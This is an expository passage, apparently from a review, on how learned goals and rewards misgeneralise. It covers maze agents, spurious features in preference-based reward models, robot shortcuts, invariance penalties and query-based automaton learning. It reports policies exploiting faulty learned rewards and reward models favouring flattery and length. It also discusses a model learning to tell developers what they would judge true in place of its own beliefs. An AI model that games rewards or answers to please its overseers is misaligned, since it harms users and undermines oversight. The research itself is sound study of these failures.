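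The researchers trained each agent to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some agents on a second object. This produced 108 agents with different training histories. They trained a further 190 with an irrelevant object also in the maze. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour or one of two shapes that no agent had been trained to reach.

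The agents had largely consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

That figure measures how well an agent's choices predict its other choices. Predicting those choices from the agent's training history alone is harder. Brown and Young's model represents an agent's values with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. It predicted the favoured object in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% when they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, a version given only the last training stage scored 77.3%, and a version given both stages but not their order scored 87.1%, so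 order made little difference overall.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but not always. The model's estimates of how strongly each feature drives generalisation were:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Plus, ring | 6.1 each |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had very little influence, possibly because the maze walls were black.

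This may help explain an earlier, opposite result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. The two experiments used different networks and images, so they are not directly comparable, but both suggest that the outcome depends on the particular colours and shapes.

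When the coffee machine stands on the only tiled cell, a policy could likewise learn to seek either the machine or the tile. Minimising states or labels cannot settle which, but a neural network may well learn to seek whichever is easier to detect in its images, regardless of which one the owner wants.

Early goals also tended to persist. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The second stage of training contained neither, so the agent never lost reward by valuing them. When the two goals shared a feature, the old value could also block a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more after the second stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

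If steps in a task behave like these objects, training in a second house may correct a policy less thoroughly than it corrects an automaton. Suppose an agent trains in House 1 and then in a house without carpet. A learner that keeps all its data rejects A′ as soon as it receives a reward at the stairs in the second house. A policy may learn to reach those stairs and still be drawn to carpet in a third house, because training in the second house never penalised that attraction. Brown and Young did not test this. Their goals were single objects, not sequences of steps, and they trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one algorithm.

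### Language-model agents

Language models can learn an unnecessary step from a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, so the computer always asked for their values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

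The model behaved as if the task were "ask at least one question, then answer", which has the same form as "step on carpet, then reach the stairs". But the prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, so unlike the data from House 1, the prompt included enough information to rule out the extra step.

In a more recent experiment with keys, described in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to navigate mazes written as text. The model could see the whole maze, and its instructions explained what keys and doors did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

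With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

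This is weaker evidence of a misgeneralised goal than the original keys-and-chests experiment. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs in the maze without a door, so the key distracted it without replacing its goal. Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the model took the same route in the two-route maze when no key was there, so the 67.3% figure has no measured baseline. They did not train the model on these mazes, so any attraction to keys must come from its earlier training. It may come from text in which keys are usually worth having, but the experiment was not designed to find the cause.

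In a theoretical paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) find the same ambiguity in training a model to answer questions honestly. They consider a developer who rewards correct answers but cannot observe everything the model is asked about. The model could learn to report what it believes, or to give whichever answer the developer would judge to be true. If the developer's judgements are always correct in training, both policies earn full reward. The two policies give different answers later, when the developer is wrong about something the model knows.

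Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy is certain to produce an honest model when the feedback depends only on the model's behaviour, even if that feedback is perfect. The reasoning resembles the case of the two owners with identical houses. Training could still produce an honest model if the training's biases happen to favour honesty.

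## Spurious correlation in learned objectives

A spurious correlation is a relation that helps a model predict its training data but has nothing to do with what the model is supposed to learn. A standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. More data can help correct this error if it includes exceptions, such as a cow on a beach. The same is true of a learned carpet step in many houses, but House 1 has no exceptions, so more data from it cannot help.

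### Frequent features and unavoidable ones

In the earlier example of stairs with a second entrance behind a sofa, 1% of successful episodes avoided the carpet, and a single one of these refuted A′. For a 95% chance of at least one such exception in n successes, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so the learner needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 successful episodes. For any small exception rate p, the number is roughly 3/p, so a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 successes. If p is 0, as in House 1, no number of episodes is enough.

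The same formula gives an upper limit on the exception rate when a record contains no exceptions. After 1,000 successes that all cross the carpet, a learner can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. More episodes lower this limit but never bring it to zero. The learner needs other information, such as the dynamics of the house, to distinguish a rare exception from an impossible one.

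Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would happen under different choices, has a name for the missing ingredient. The positivity condition requires

P(T = t | X = x) > 0

for every option t under comparison and every situation x of interest. If doctors never give a drug to patients with kidney disease, their records cannot show how the drug affects such patients, however many records there are. For A and A′, the relevant option is reaching the stairs without touching carpet. Its probability in House 1 is 0 under every policy, which is why the two automata produce identical data there.

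Positivity can also fail because of how people collected the data. A laboratory may film one task only from the left and another only from the right, even though it could move the cameras. More recordings from the same positions would not help, but one afternoon of recording with the cameras swapped would.

Even when positivity holds, exceptions may not be enough to rule out a wrong objective. Most reward learners fit data only approximately, so they can keep an objective that fails on a minority of cases, like the trained policies in the previous section.

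### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

In preference-based reward learning, a person compares two episodes, A and B, and says which is better. The learner looks for a reward function that makes these answers likely under the formula

P(B preferred to A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

where R is the total reward of an episode. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated the answers from a known true reward, gave the learner 52,326 comparisons per task, and trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

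| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so poor policy training does not explain the failures.

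In the feeding task, let d be the distance of the spoon in front of the person's mouth, with negative values behind it. The robot should make the absolute distance |d| small. In almost all the training episodes, the spoon approached from the front, where |d| and d are equal, so a reward for lowering d ranked those episodes correctly. But 10 centimetres behind the mouth, d is −10, which gets a higher reward than 0, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

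The simulator allowed the robot to move behind the head, as the trained robot did, but few if any training episodes included this movement. The problem was therefore the data's coverage, and comparisons that included such episodes could have corrected it. Removing irrelevant features from the learner's input did not help with the feeding task, because the misleading feature was the relevant one in the wrong form.

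In the reaching task, irrelevant features did cause harm. Episodes with fast-moving joints had slightly higher true rewards on average. The learned reward picked up this weak correlation, and the robot exploited it by folding its arm and spinning far faster than in any training episode. Fast joint movement was merely a frequent feature, but optimising the learned reward took the robot to states where that movement no longer correlated with true reward.

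Accuracy on held-out comparisons did little to reveal faulty rewards. Tien and colleagues found that some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same gaps. To find the errors, the researchers examined which inputs raised or lowered the learned reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell had already used similar methods to audit learned rewards.

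### Reward models that favour length and format

Chatbot developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a data set behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list format, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

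These features were common but not universal. More than a third of the pairs that differed in format were exceptions, so a learner could find one in fewer than 299 comparisons. Yet when the researchers added a list format to answers and changed little else, the models they tested favoured the list version 89.5% of the time.

Some of this preference may be legitimate. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on only about 15% of the pairs that differed in format, but on more than half of those that differed in jargon or vagueness. Whether a list format is a spurious feature or part of what people want depends on the people, just as some owners cared about the mat and others did not.

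An invented example shows how a wrong weight can survive plenty of exceptions. Suppose people choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, whether it is 1 point better or 3 points better, and never consider length. The comparisons come in three types:

| The better answer is | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 point better and one unit longer | 45% |
| 1 point better and one unit shorter | 5% |
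| 3 points better and equally long | 50% |

Fitting a reward of a × quality + b × length to unlimited data, using the preference formula above, gives a ≈ 0.51 and b ≈ 0.66. When the shorter of two answers is 1 point better, this reward gives the longer one a 54% chance of being chosen, although people chose the shorter one in 80% of such comparisons. The reward must rise in proportion to quality, whereas people's choices do not become more reliable as the quality gap grows. Adding a weight for length improves the fit in the most common close comparisons but worsens it in the rare ones.

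Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse the general problem in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on features. They identify two causes: the winning answers have more of the spurious feature on average, or the feature correlates with real quality. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) summarise this work in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* and say that the problem remains even with infinite data and no mistaken preferences.

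That conclusion does not apply to every set of comparisons. If people's choices followed the preference formula exactly, with a reward based on quality alone, unlimited data would drive b to zero as long as length and quality sometimes varied separately. In the invented example, b stays positive because the model has the wrong form. If the difference in length between two answers always equaled the difference in quality, even a model of the right form could not determine b.

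As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, with the winner chosen at random. In the invented example, adding one tie with a length difference of one unit for every original comparison reduces b from 0.66 to 0.18. The reward is then higher for the better, shorter answer 59% of the time.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. Selecting the ties with the largest score differences, or those with the largest estimated effect, achieved similar reductions with fewer ties than selecting at random. In House 1, a tie would have to compare an arrival over the carpet with an arrival that doesn't cross it, but no episode there can include an arrival that doesn't cross the carpet.

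Curating training data to remove a bias can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise or a wordy correct one. The wrong answers and the concise correct ones averaged about 180 words, and the wordy correct ones averaged 477. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, tended to penalise wordy answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Length was only a correlate in this data too, since curation could reverse its effect.

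Suppressing one feature can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Training without the penalty caused neither the increase in overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy.

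One paper proves that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. Testing the retrained model's own answers, while measuring several features at once, can distinguish the two. None of the 30 published mitigation studies reviewed in the paper reported enough evidence to establish success. The paper's theory assumes that no feature is an exact combination of the others, so it covers correlated features but not inseparable ones.

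Researchers can also plant a correlation of known strength. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes adding a flattering phrase to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions are independent, 64% of pairs have the phrase only on the chosen answer, and 4% are exceptions that have it only on the rejected one. A learner then has a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception within 74 pairs. There would be no exceptions if the phrase were added to every chosen answer and no rejected ones.

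### Robots that read the scene as the task

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In their training data, the instruction often adds little information beyond the images. In a test on 24 household tasks, *LangForce* (2026) reports an average success rate of 47.8% for a policy that received both images and instructions and 44.6% for one that received only images. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image alone nearly determined the task.

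Policies rely more on instructions when the scene leaves the task open. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares success rates across several such models when instructions are missing or wrong. Success rates were at least twice as high on tasks with clear visual cues as on tasks with ambiguous scenes. In one test, a robot told not to do a task did it in 29 of 30 runs.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm on one object and instruction filmed only from viewpoint A, and on another object and instruction filmed only from viewpoint B. When they gave the arm the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out the first. Positivity failed in the training data because each viewpoint perfectly predicted the task, although the researchers could have filmed the missing combinations.

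Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success on the swapped combinations from 20% to 75%, and the robot stopped basing its behavior on the viewpoint. Computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success to 55%.

Even with the third object, the data still fit a version of the shortcut, "follow the instruction for the third object, but otherwise follow the viewpoint". The robot avoided this rule presumably because ignoring the viewpoint altogether was easier to learn. The extra data therefore depended on the learner's bias to prevent the shortcut, whereas filming the missing combinations would have contradicted the shortcut directly.

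Xing and colleagues also give a formula for how strongly viewpoint and task are linked when a data set consists of two equal halves that have no viewpoint or task in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety, measured in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within the two halves. With one viewpoint and one task in each half, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each half, C is 8 and the link is 1/3.

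Variety within each half lowers the formula's score, which suggests a weaker shortcut, but the viewpoint still reveals with certainty which half an episode belongs to. The score falls only because that information is compared with a larger amount of other information. In simulation, greater variety did help policies succeed on unseen combinations, so it can make a shortcut harder to learn without supplying the missing cases. But when the researchers went from two viewpoints to ten and gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on unseen combinations fell to zero.

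Models can also confuse an object with its usual place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models in scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another. Five almost always reached for the old place. The sixth, π0.5, found the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. In the original scenes, reaching for the named object and reaching for its training place had always been the same movement.

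The researchers then asked for a different object without changing the scene. Three models still went where the scene's original task had required. The other three usually went to where the new object had been during training, so they used the instruction, but mainly to recall a location.

π0.5 contained a better rule that training had not forced it to use. Its instruction influences its movements through two pathways: through the image, where it helps to locate the named object, and directly. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second without retraining,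 which raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

A feature that never changes can also cause problems. *TransMASK*, by Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, trains robots to ignore irrelevant parts of a scene. It multiplies the robot's description of the scene by a learned matrix, the mask. The entries in each row add up to 1, so giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others. The method learns the mask only from the demonstrator's actions, without labels for which features matter.

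In the simulations in *TransMASK* (2026), the mask was trained on demonstrations that used a wooden table under constant lighting. The table predicted nothing because it was the same in every episode. On a marble table with changing light, every policy's success fell by at least 45%, although the masked policies usually did better than the alternatives. Two comparison methods trained on both tables had drops this large too, so the marble table's absence from training was not the only cause. *TransMASK* attributes the masked policies' drop to small weights that the mask still gave to raw image features.

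### Learning what several sources agree on

A learner that knows where its data came from can look for features that matter in the same way in every source. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies this idea to inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose several teachers walk to the same goal by different routes, and one supplies most of the demonstrations. A learner that pools all the demonstrations under the label "expert" may reward the places on that teacher's route as if they were part of the goal.

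Their method keeps the sources separate. It represents an episode by learned features and, for each source e, calculates

penalty(e) = ‖ average features in the demonstrations from e − average features that the learned reward predicts ‖².

The learner maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations minus λ times the penalties, where λ sets their strength. (The paper has a plus sign before the penalty, but a penalty must be subtracted when maximising.) The penalties are all zero only if one reward matches every source.

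Suppose two teachers always reach the stairs, but one crosses a carpet in 90% of demonstrations and the other in 10%. A reward fitted to the pooled data might predict crossings in 50% of episodes. The carpet feature then adds 0.4² = 0.16, the squared difference between the predicted and observed rates, to each teacher's penalty, while the stairs feature adds nothing. The learner can avoid this penalty by leaving the carpet out of its features.

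Ovinnikov and colleagues first tested the method in a grid where three groups of teachers took different routes from one corner to the opposite one. The groups were very unequal in size, with 40, 10 and 1 demonstrations according to the text, but 400, 25 and 3 according to a figure caption. Without the penalty, the learned reward overfitted the recorded routes and partly failed to indicate the goal. With the penalty, the reward reflected all the routes. The researchers judged this from maps of the reward and did not test the rewards in a grid with new obstacles.

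A larger test used five simulated walking robots, with ten demonstrations each. The researchers learned a reward, randomly altered the masses of the robot's body parts, and trained a new policy from scratch on that reward. They compared the penalty with no regularisation and with a smoothness penalty, which discourages abrupt changes in the reward and ignores where the demonstrations came from. With AIRL as the underlying method, the average true rewards were:

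| Robot | No regularisation | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The gains over no regularisation are large, but they are weak evidence that the penalty removed spurious features. For the hopper and the half-cheetah, the smoothness penalty did about as well. The researchers varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to the experts' actions, not by giving the experts different habits. They also chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, in a way that requires access to the true reward.

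A more basic limit is that no method of this kind can penalize a spurious feature that is the same in every source. If every teacher works in House 1, they all cross the carpet in every successful demonstration, so a reward that predicts a crossing every time incurs no penalty for the carpet feature, however large λ is. The same is true of demonstrations from many houses if the only way to the stairs in each is over a carpet. Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that the sources differ in their dynamics, starting states or teachers' preferences, but the difference must also affect the spurious feature. Teachers who start in different rooms of House 1, for example, still have to cross the carpet.

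The sample-size calculation therefore applies to houses as well as to episodes. If 1% of houses have a bare route, a learner needs 299 randomly chosen houses for a 95% chance of including one. Running 10,000 episodes in each of ten houses still samples only ten houses. Even if one house in five has a bare route, there is an 11% chance that none of the ten does.

Variation between sources can also lead the learner to drop something that matters. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes training a robot so that its visual features stop predicting which task it is doing. This helps when the scene is a shortcut, but could remove useful information if the scene is meant to settle an ambiguous instruction. The invariance penalty has a similar weakness. Suppose an owner wants clean wheels, and one teacher always uses the mat while a careless one uses it half the time. Use of the mat then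 varies between sources, as an irrelevant carpet would, so the penalty encourages the learner to leave it out.

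## Evidence that separates the task from the environment

A new house helps correct a learned specification only if it adds a trace on which the remaining candidate specifications disagree. Someone can build or choose a house that produces such a trace. If no such house is available, a person or a language model can judge a description of the trace instead.

### One useful house and a hundred useless ones

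Suppose a learner trains on the same task in k houses, the labels mean the same thing in each, and Tᵢ is the set of traces attainable in house i. If A is the true automaton, a candidate A′ survives all the data exactly when

L(A) ∩ (T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ) = L(A′) ∩ (T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ).

The surviving specifications are therefore those that agree with the truth on every trace that at least one house can produce.

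Automaton A ("reach the stairs") and automaton A′ ("step on carpet, then reach the stairs") give different rewards only when an agent reaches the stairs without first stepping on carpet. In House 2, the stairs adjoin a bare cell, so an agent can read ∅ and then {stairs}. A reward of 1 for that episode rules out A′ and a reward of 0 rules out A, so one episode is enough to decide between them.

A hundred houses in which every route to the stairs crosses carpet can still rule out some candidates. For example, if one house has a bare landing between the carpet and the stairs, a success there refutes the rule that carpet must come immediately before the stairs. But because none of the houses allows an arrival without crossing carpet, A and A′ both remain candidates.

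Anyone who knows the layout of a new house can check in advance whether the house will help distinguish the two automata. They can run a model of the house together with both automata and look for a reachable triple of states in which only one automaton accepts.

A learner that sees only demonstrations needs more than an environment with an informative route, because the teacher may never take it. If the carpeted route takes 4 moves and the bare one 12, a teacher with either task crosses the carpet. A house that separates the tasks better has the stairs close by and its only carpet in a distant room. In that house, a teacher with task A walks straight to the stairs, while a teacher with task A′ makes a detour to the carpet. For numerical rewards, the rank condition for two experts plays a similar role.

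### Letting the learner choose the next environment

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert gives the next demonstration. The learner keeps a probability for each possible reward function R. For each available environment e, it finds the policy π with the smallest expected regret, and it then picks the environment where this smallest regret is largest:

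max over e of min over π of E_R [ V\*(R, e) − V(π, R, e) ].

Here V\*(R, e) is the best value any policy can achieve under R in e, V(π, R, e) is the value of π, and E_R is the average over reward functions. The learner thus chooses the environment where its uncertainty would lose it the most value.

To apply the rule to the carpet, suppose the learner considers A and A′ equally likely. The state records whether the agent has touched carpet, and the first arrival at the stairs ends the episode. With the values from the earlier examples, the rule scores three houses as follows:

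| Next house | Best policy given the uncertainty | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| House 1 | Cross the carpet to the stairs | 0 |
| No carpet | Walk to the stairs | 0 |
| Carpet in a distant room | Make the detour | 0.19 |

In the last house, the direct walk loses nothing under A and 0.44 under A′, an average of 0.22. The detour loses 0.37 under A and nothing under A′, an average of 0.19. The rule therefore selects this house, where a single demonstration would be strong evidence.

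A demonstration in the house without carpet would also be informative, because an expert with task A would walk to the stairs and one with task A′ would have nothing to aim for. The house still scores zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider the low score of such environments an advantage, because the rule then rarely selects an environment where the expert's task is impossible.

They also prove that when the largest of these regrets reaches zero, the average of the remaining reward functions gives optimal behaviour in every available environment. If all the available houses are like House 1, the largest regret is zero from the start and A′ is not ruled out.

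The first test was a maze with three goals and some strips of lava. The learner could move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze was fixed, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. With random mazes, the learner also failed to find all the goals, and some of the mazes were impossible to solve.

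A second set of tests used a maze with continuous movement and three simulated robots. The researchers prepared 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, with extra walls in the maze and altered gravity or body parts for the robots. Every learner received 50 demonstrations. Learners that used several environments applied a version of AIRL with one shared reward and a separate shaping term for each environment. The scores below are for the unseen test environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level.

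| What the learner did | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred a reward from environments it chose | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Inferred a reward from random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Inferred a reward from the original environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied the expert's actions in the original environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments helped in most cases, but the benefit of choosing them deliberately rather than at random is less certain. Random choice did slightly better for the hopper and the half-cheetah. Deliberate choice did better in the maze and for the swimmer, but the advantage was only 1.5 and 1.2 times its standard error, respectively. For the swimmer, copying actions worked better than every learned reward.

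In the continuous maze, more demonstrations in the original environment did not significantly improve performance. With a new environment after every five demonstrations, performance rose to about 65% of the expert's level at 25 demonstrations and then levelled off.

### Generating tasks and environments together

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varies the tasks as well as the environments. Its method, ATLAS, trains one agent on many pairings of grid worlds with reward machines. The agent receives the reward machine as an input, so it never has to infer the task.

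When tasks and grids were drawn independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, because a task may mention a red door in a grid that has no doors. Drawing only tasks that mention objects in the grid raised this to 83.4%. ATLAS stores the pairs where it estimates the agent's regret to be highest and trains the agent on them. One version also edits the stored grids and tasks. With independent sampling, an agent trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while ATLAS did far better. When tasks were matched to the objects in the grid, training on random pairs worked about as well as ATLAS, and the agent solved about 92% of the hand-designed test problems.

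Some of those test problems separate the task from the environment on purpose. In one, the agent has to patrol rooms behind locked doors. Its reward machine doesn't mention keys, so the agent must work out that it needs them in this grid. Such a specification would still be correct if the doors were unlocked.

A similar generator could search for a house that separates A from A′, but it would need a different score. In a house without carpet, A′ is impossible, so its regret is zero and ATLAS would tend to discard that pair of task and house. Matching tasks to the objects in the grid would exclude the pair from the start. A generator for testing specifications should keep any house where one candidate accepts a trace and another rejects it.

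### Asking about traces instead of producing them

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes a learner that questions a teacher who knows the correct automaton. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the correct automaton accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher gives a counterexample, a sequence that the proposed automaton classifies wrongly.

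Angluin's algorithm, L\*, keeps one sequence for each automaton state it has found, along with a list of endings for telling states apart. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, gives a version with these steps:

1. Extend each stored sequence by each possible label, and ask about the result with every ending on the list.
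2. If the answers match those for a stored sequence, the two lead to the same state. Otherwise, store the extended sequence as a new state and return to step 1.
3. Once every extension matches, build the automaton and ask whether it is correct.
4. If the teacher gives a counterexample, use it to find a new state and a new ending, then return to step 1.

Suppose the only labels are ∅, {carpet} and {stairs}, and acceptance is permanent. The learner begins by asking about the empty sequence and each label on its own. The teacher accepts {stairs} if A is the true automaton and rejects it if A′ is, so one of these first four questions separates the two. If A′ is true, the teacher rejects all four sequences, and the learner proposes an automaton that rejects everything. If the teacher's counterexample is {carpet} followed by {stairs}, the learner reaches A′ after 17 different membership queries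 and a second equivalence query.

An agent in House 1 can never reach the stairs on its first move, but its owner can easily say whether a trace in which it did would satisfy the task. The answer depends on what the owner wants, so no house has to produce the trace.

The number of questions grows quickly, however. For an automaton with m states and an alphabet of |Σ| labels, the lecture notes give a limit of m equivalence queries and

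m²(1 + |Σ|) + m log₂ n

membership queries, where n is the length of the longest counterexample. With five features that can occur in any combination, there are 32 labels. For a five-state automaton, the first term alone allows 825 questions.

Equivalence queries are harder for people to answer because the teacher has to find any mistake in a complete specification. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study did poorly at a similar task.

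### When the agent has to act out the answer

Some versions of L\* use the environment as the teacher. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019), the agent answers a membership query by trying to produce the sequence and observing the reward. If the agent cannot produce the sequence within a fixed number of attempts, the learner records it as rejected.

In House 1, the agent can't reach the stairs without carpet, so under this procedure the learner would record that the task rejects arriving without it, even if A is true. If the learner treats every impossible sequence this way, its answers will match the strictest candidate, which accepts only L(A) ∩ T. The procedure can also wrongly record unlikely sequences as rejected. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a sequence, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

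Gaon and Brafman prove that their method converges to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the agent can eventually produce every sequence in a query.

Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) assume in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* that the agent knows the dynamics, so it can plan how to produce a sequence. If its best plan succeeds with probability α, it observes the sequence at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. No plan can produce an arrival without carpet in House 1, so α is 0 there. The planner can therefore recognise that the agent can't test in House 1 whether such an arrival satisfies the task, but it can't supply the answer.

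Rens and colleagues replace equivalence queries with experience. An expert states a value that the agent should be able to achieve. If the learned machine predicts a lower value, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Rens and colleagues state that random actions find one with probability 1 if and only if the learned and true machines are not equivalent. House 1 shows that this is correct only if "equivalent" means that the machines agree on attainable sequences. The expert's value doesn't distinguish A from A′ either, because both predict the same value in House 1.

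The method also has to act out many answers, averaging 835, 850 and 6,060 membership queries on three small problems. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a related method that trains an agent to find a path that answers each query. This method also can't answer a query when no such path exists.

### Longer trajectories in the same house

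The learner in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* selects its queries more selectively. It has a model of the environment and can query how an expert would act after a given sequence of cells. Each query compares two sequences that end in the same cell, because any difference in the expert's behaviour must then come from different machine states.

The learner first finds many machines that fit short sequences. It then extends the sequences by one step and looks for pairs that lead to the same state in half of the candidates and to different states in the other half. A difference in the expert's behaviour then eliminates about half of the candidates at once.

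In a task where a robot patrols four rooms, 1,152 candidates fitted all sequences of up to six cells. Only 36 were correct, and those 36 differed only in the names of states and labels. When the learner chose up to 250 questions for each added step, it narrowed the set to those 36 by the time the sequences reached 13 cells in 96.6% of trials. Random questions left an average of 378 candidates. Storing the pairs that revealed a difference took 0.15 gigabytes when the learner chose its questions, compared with about 25 gigabytes when it used every sequence of up to nine cells.

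This method is still limited to a single environment, because every question is about a path through the same grid and the expert's answer describes how to act in that grid. A and A′ lead to the same behaviour everywhere in House 1, so the learner would have to ask what the expert would do in another house to tell them apart.

### Language models as teachers

Like a person, a language model can judge a description of an impossible trace. In *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), the model receives a written description of the task and answers membership queries with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The learner combines these answers with demonstrations through DISS, the search that uses hypothetical failures to explain a teacher's choices.

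The experiments used the grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. In half the conditions, the description left out the rule that a wet robot must dry off before recharging, as a forgetful person might. The learner could still infer this rule from two demonstrations. Without the language model, it failed to find an automaton that scored as well as the true one before the search ended. Asking the model more questions generally improved the results. Even with all the rules in the description, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations.

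Allowing the answer "unsure" improved the results. Without that option, the model often gave a definite answer even when its reasoning indicated uncertainty, which added unjustified features to the automaton. A version based on L\* did worse than one that queried only sequences on which two small candidates disagreed. L\* can't accept an uncertain answer, so the researchers recorded "unsure" as "no", which can turn missing information into a rejection, as failed attempts do in Gaon and Brafman's method.

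Many runs recovered the exact automaton. Others returned variants that were almost impossible to distinguish from it using the demonstrations in that grid. The experiment did not test these variants in another grid.

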